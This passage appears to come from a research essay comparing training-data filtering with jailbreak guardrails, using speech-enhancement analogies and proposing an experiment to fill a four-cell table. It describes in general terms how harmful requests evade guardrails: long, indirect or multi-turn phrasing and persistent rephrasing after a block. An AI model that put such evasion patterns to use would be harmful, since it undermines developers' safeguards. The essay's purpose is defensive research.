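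These predictions are an inference from speech recognition, and there are several reasons why they might fail.

In the upper left cell, only the inputs match those in deployment, because raw harmful text usually pairs such inputs with bad responses. Training on examples of good responses could improve the model in any of the four cells.

Guardrails can also block inputs instead of repairing them. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes input guards, which block harmful prompts, from input modification, which rewrites or adds to a prompt to make it harmless. Only input modification resembles speech enhancement. A blocking guardrail, like a data filter, changes only how often each kind of input reaches the model.

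If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and the guardrail blocks 90 of these and 1% of the rest, the model receives 10 harmful requests among 9,811, so their share falls from 1% to about 0.1%. In speech, much of the benefit of matched training probably came from learning the cleaner's artefacts and residue. The approved requests contain no artefacts, so the prediction in the upper right cell, that a stronger filter would help, is especially doubtful.

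The 10 harmful requests that get through are also harder for the guardrail to recognise than the 90 it blocks, perhaps because they are long, indirect or spread over several messages. If the developer used a similar classifier to filter the training data, similar text probably got through that filter too. The model would then have trained on the kinds of harmful text most likely to reach it. This is a weakness for a developer who wants to remove a dangerous capability, because the filter and the guardrail would miss the same kinds of text.

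Users can also adapt by rephrasing a blocked request, whereas kitchen noise doesn't change in response to a denoiser. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting past the guardrail, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 65% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but a single pass through a fixed test set will still understate what a persistent user can get through. Kramár and colleagues accept that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

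When the aim is to remove a capability, the lower left cell may be the right choice, especially for an open-weight model, which people can run without the developer's guardrail.

No published experiment appears to vary both the training filter and the guardrail. The nearest is by O'Brien and colleagues, who combined their filter for dangerous biology with circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous text. The combination helped when a prompt supplied the missing knowledge, and it resisted direct tampering with the model's internal states better than filtering alone did. These results support using several defences together, but they do not test the table, because circuit-breaking changes the model rather than its inputs.

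A basic version of the missing experiment would need only two models, one trained on raw text and one on filtered text, like those in *Safety Pretraining*. Because a guardrail does not alter the requests it approves, researchers could run both models once on a large set of requests, then discard the answers to requests that guardrails of different strengths would have blocked. Comparing the remaining answers would fill all four cells. Measuring the effect of adaptation would take a second stage, in which people could try again after the guardrail blocked them.
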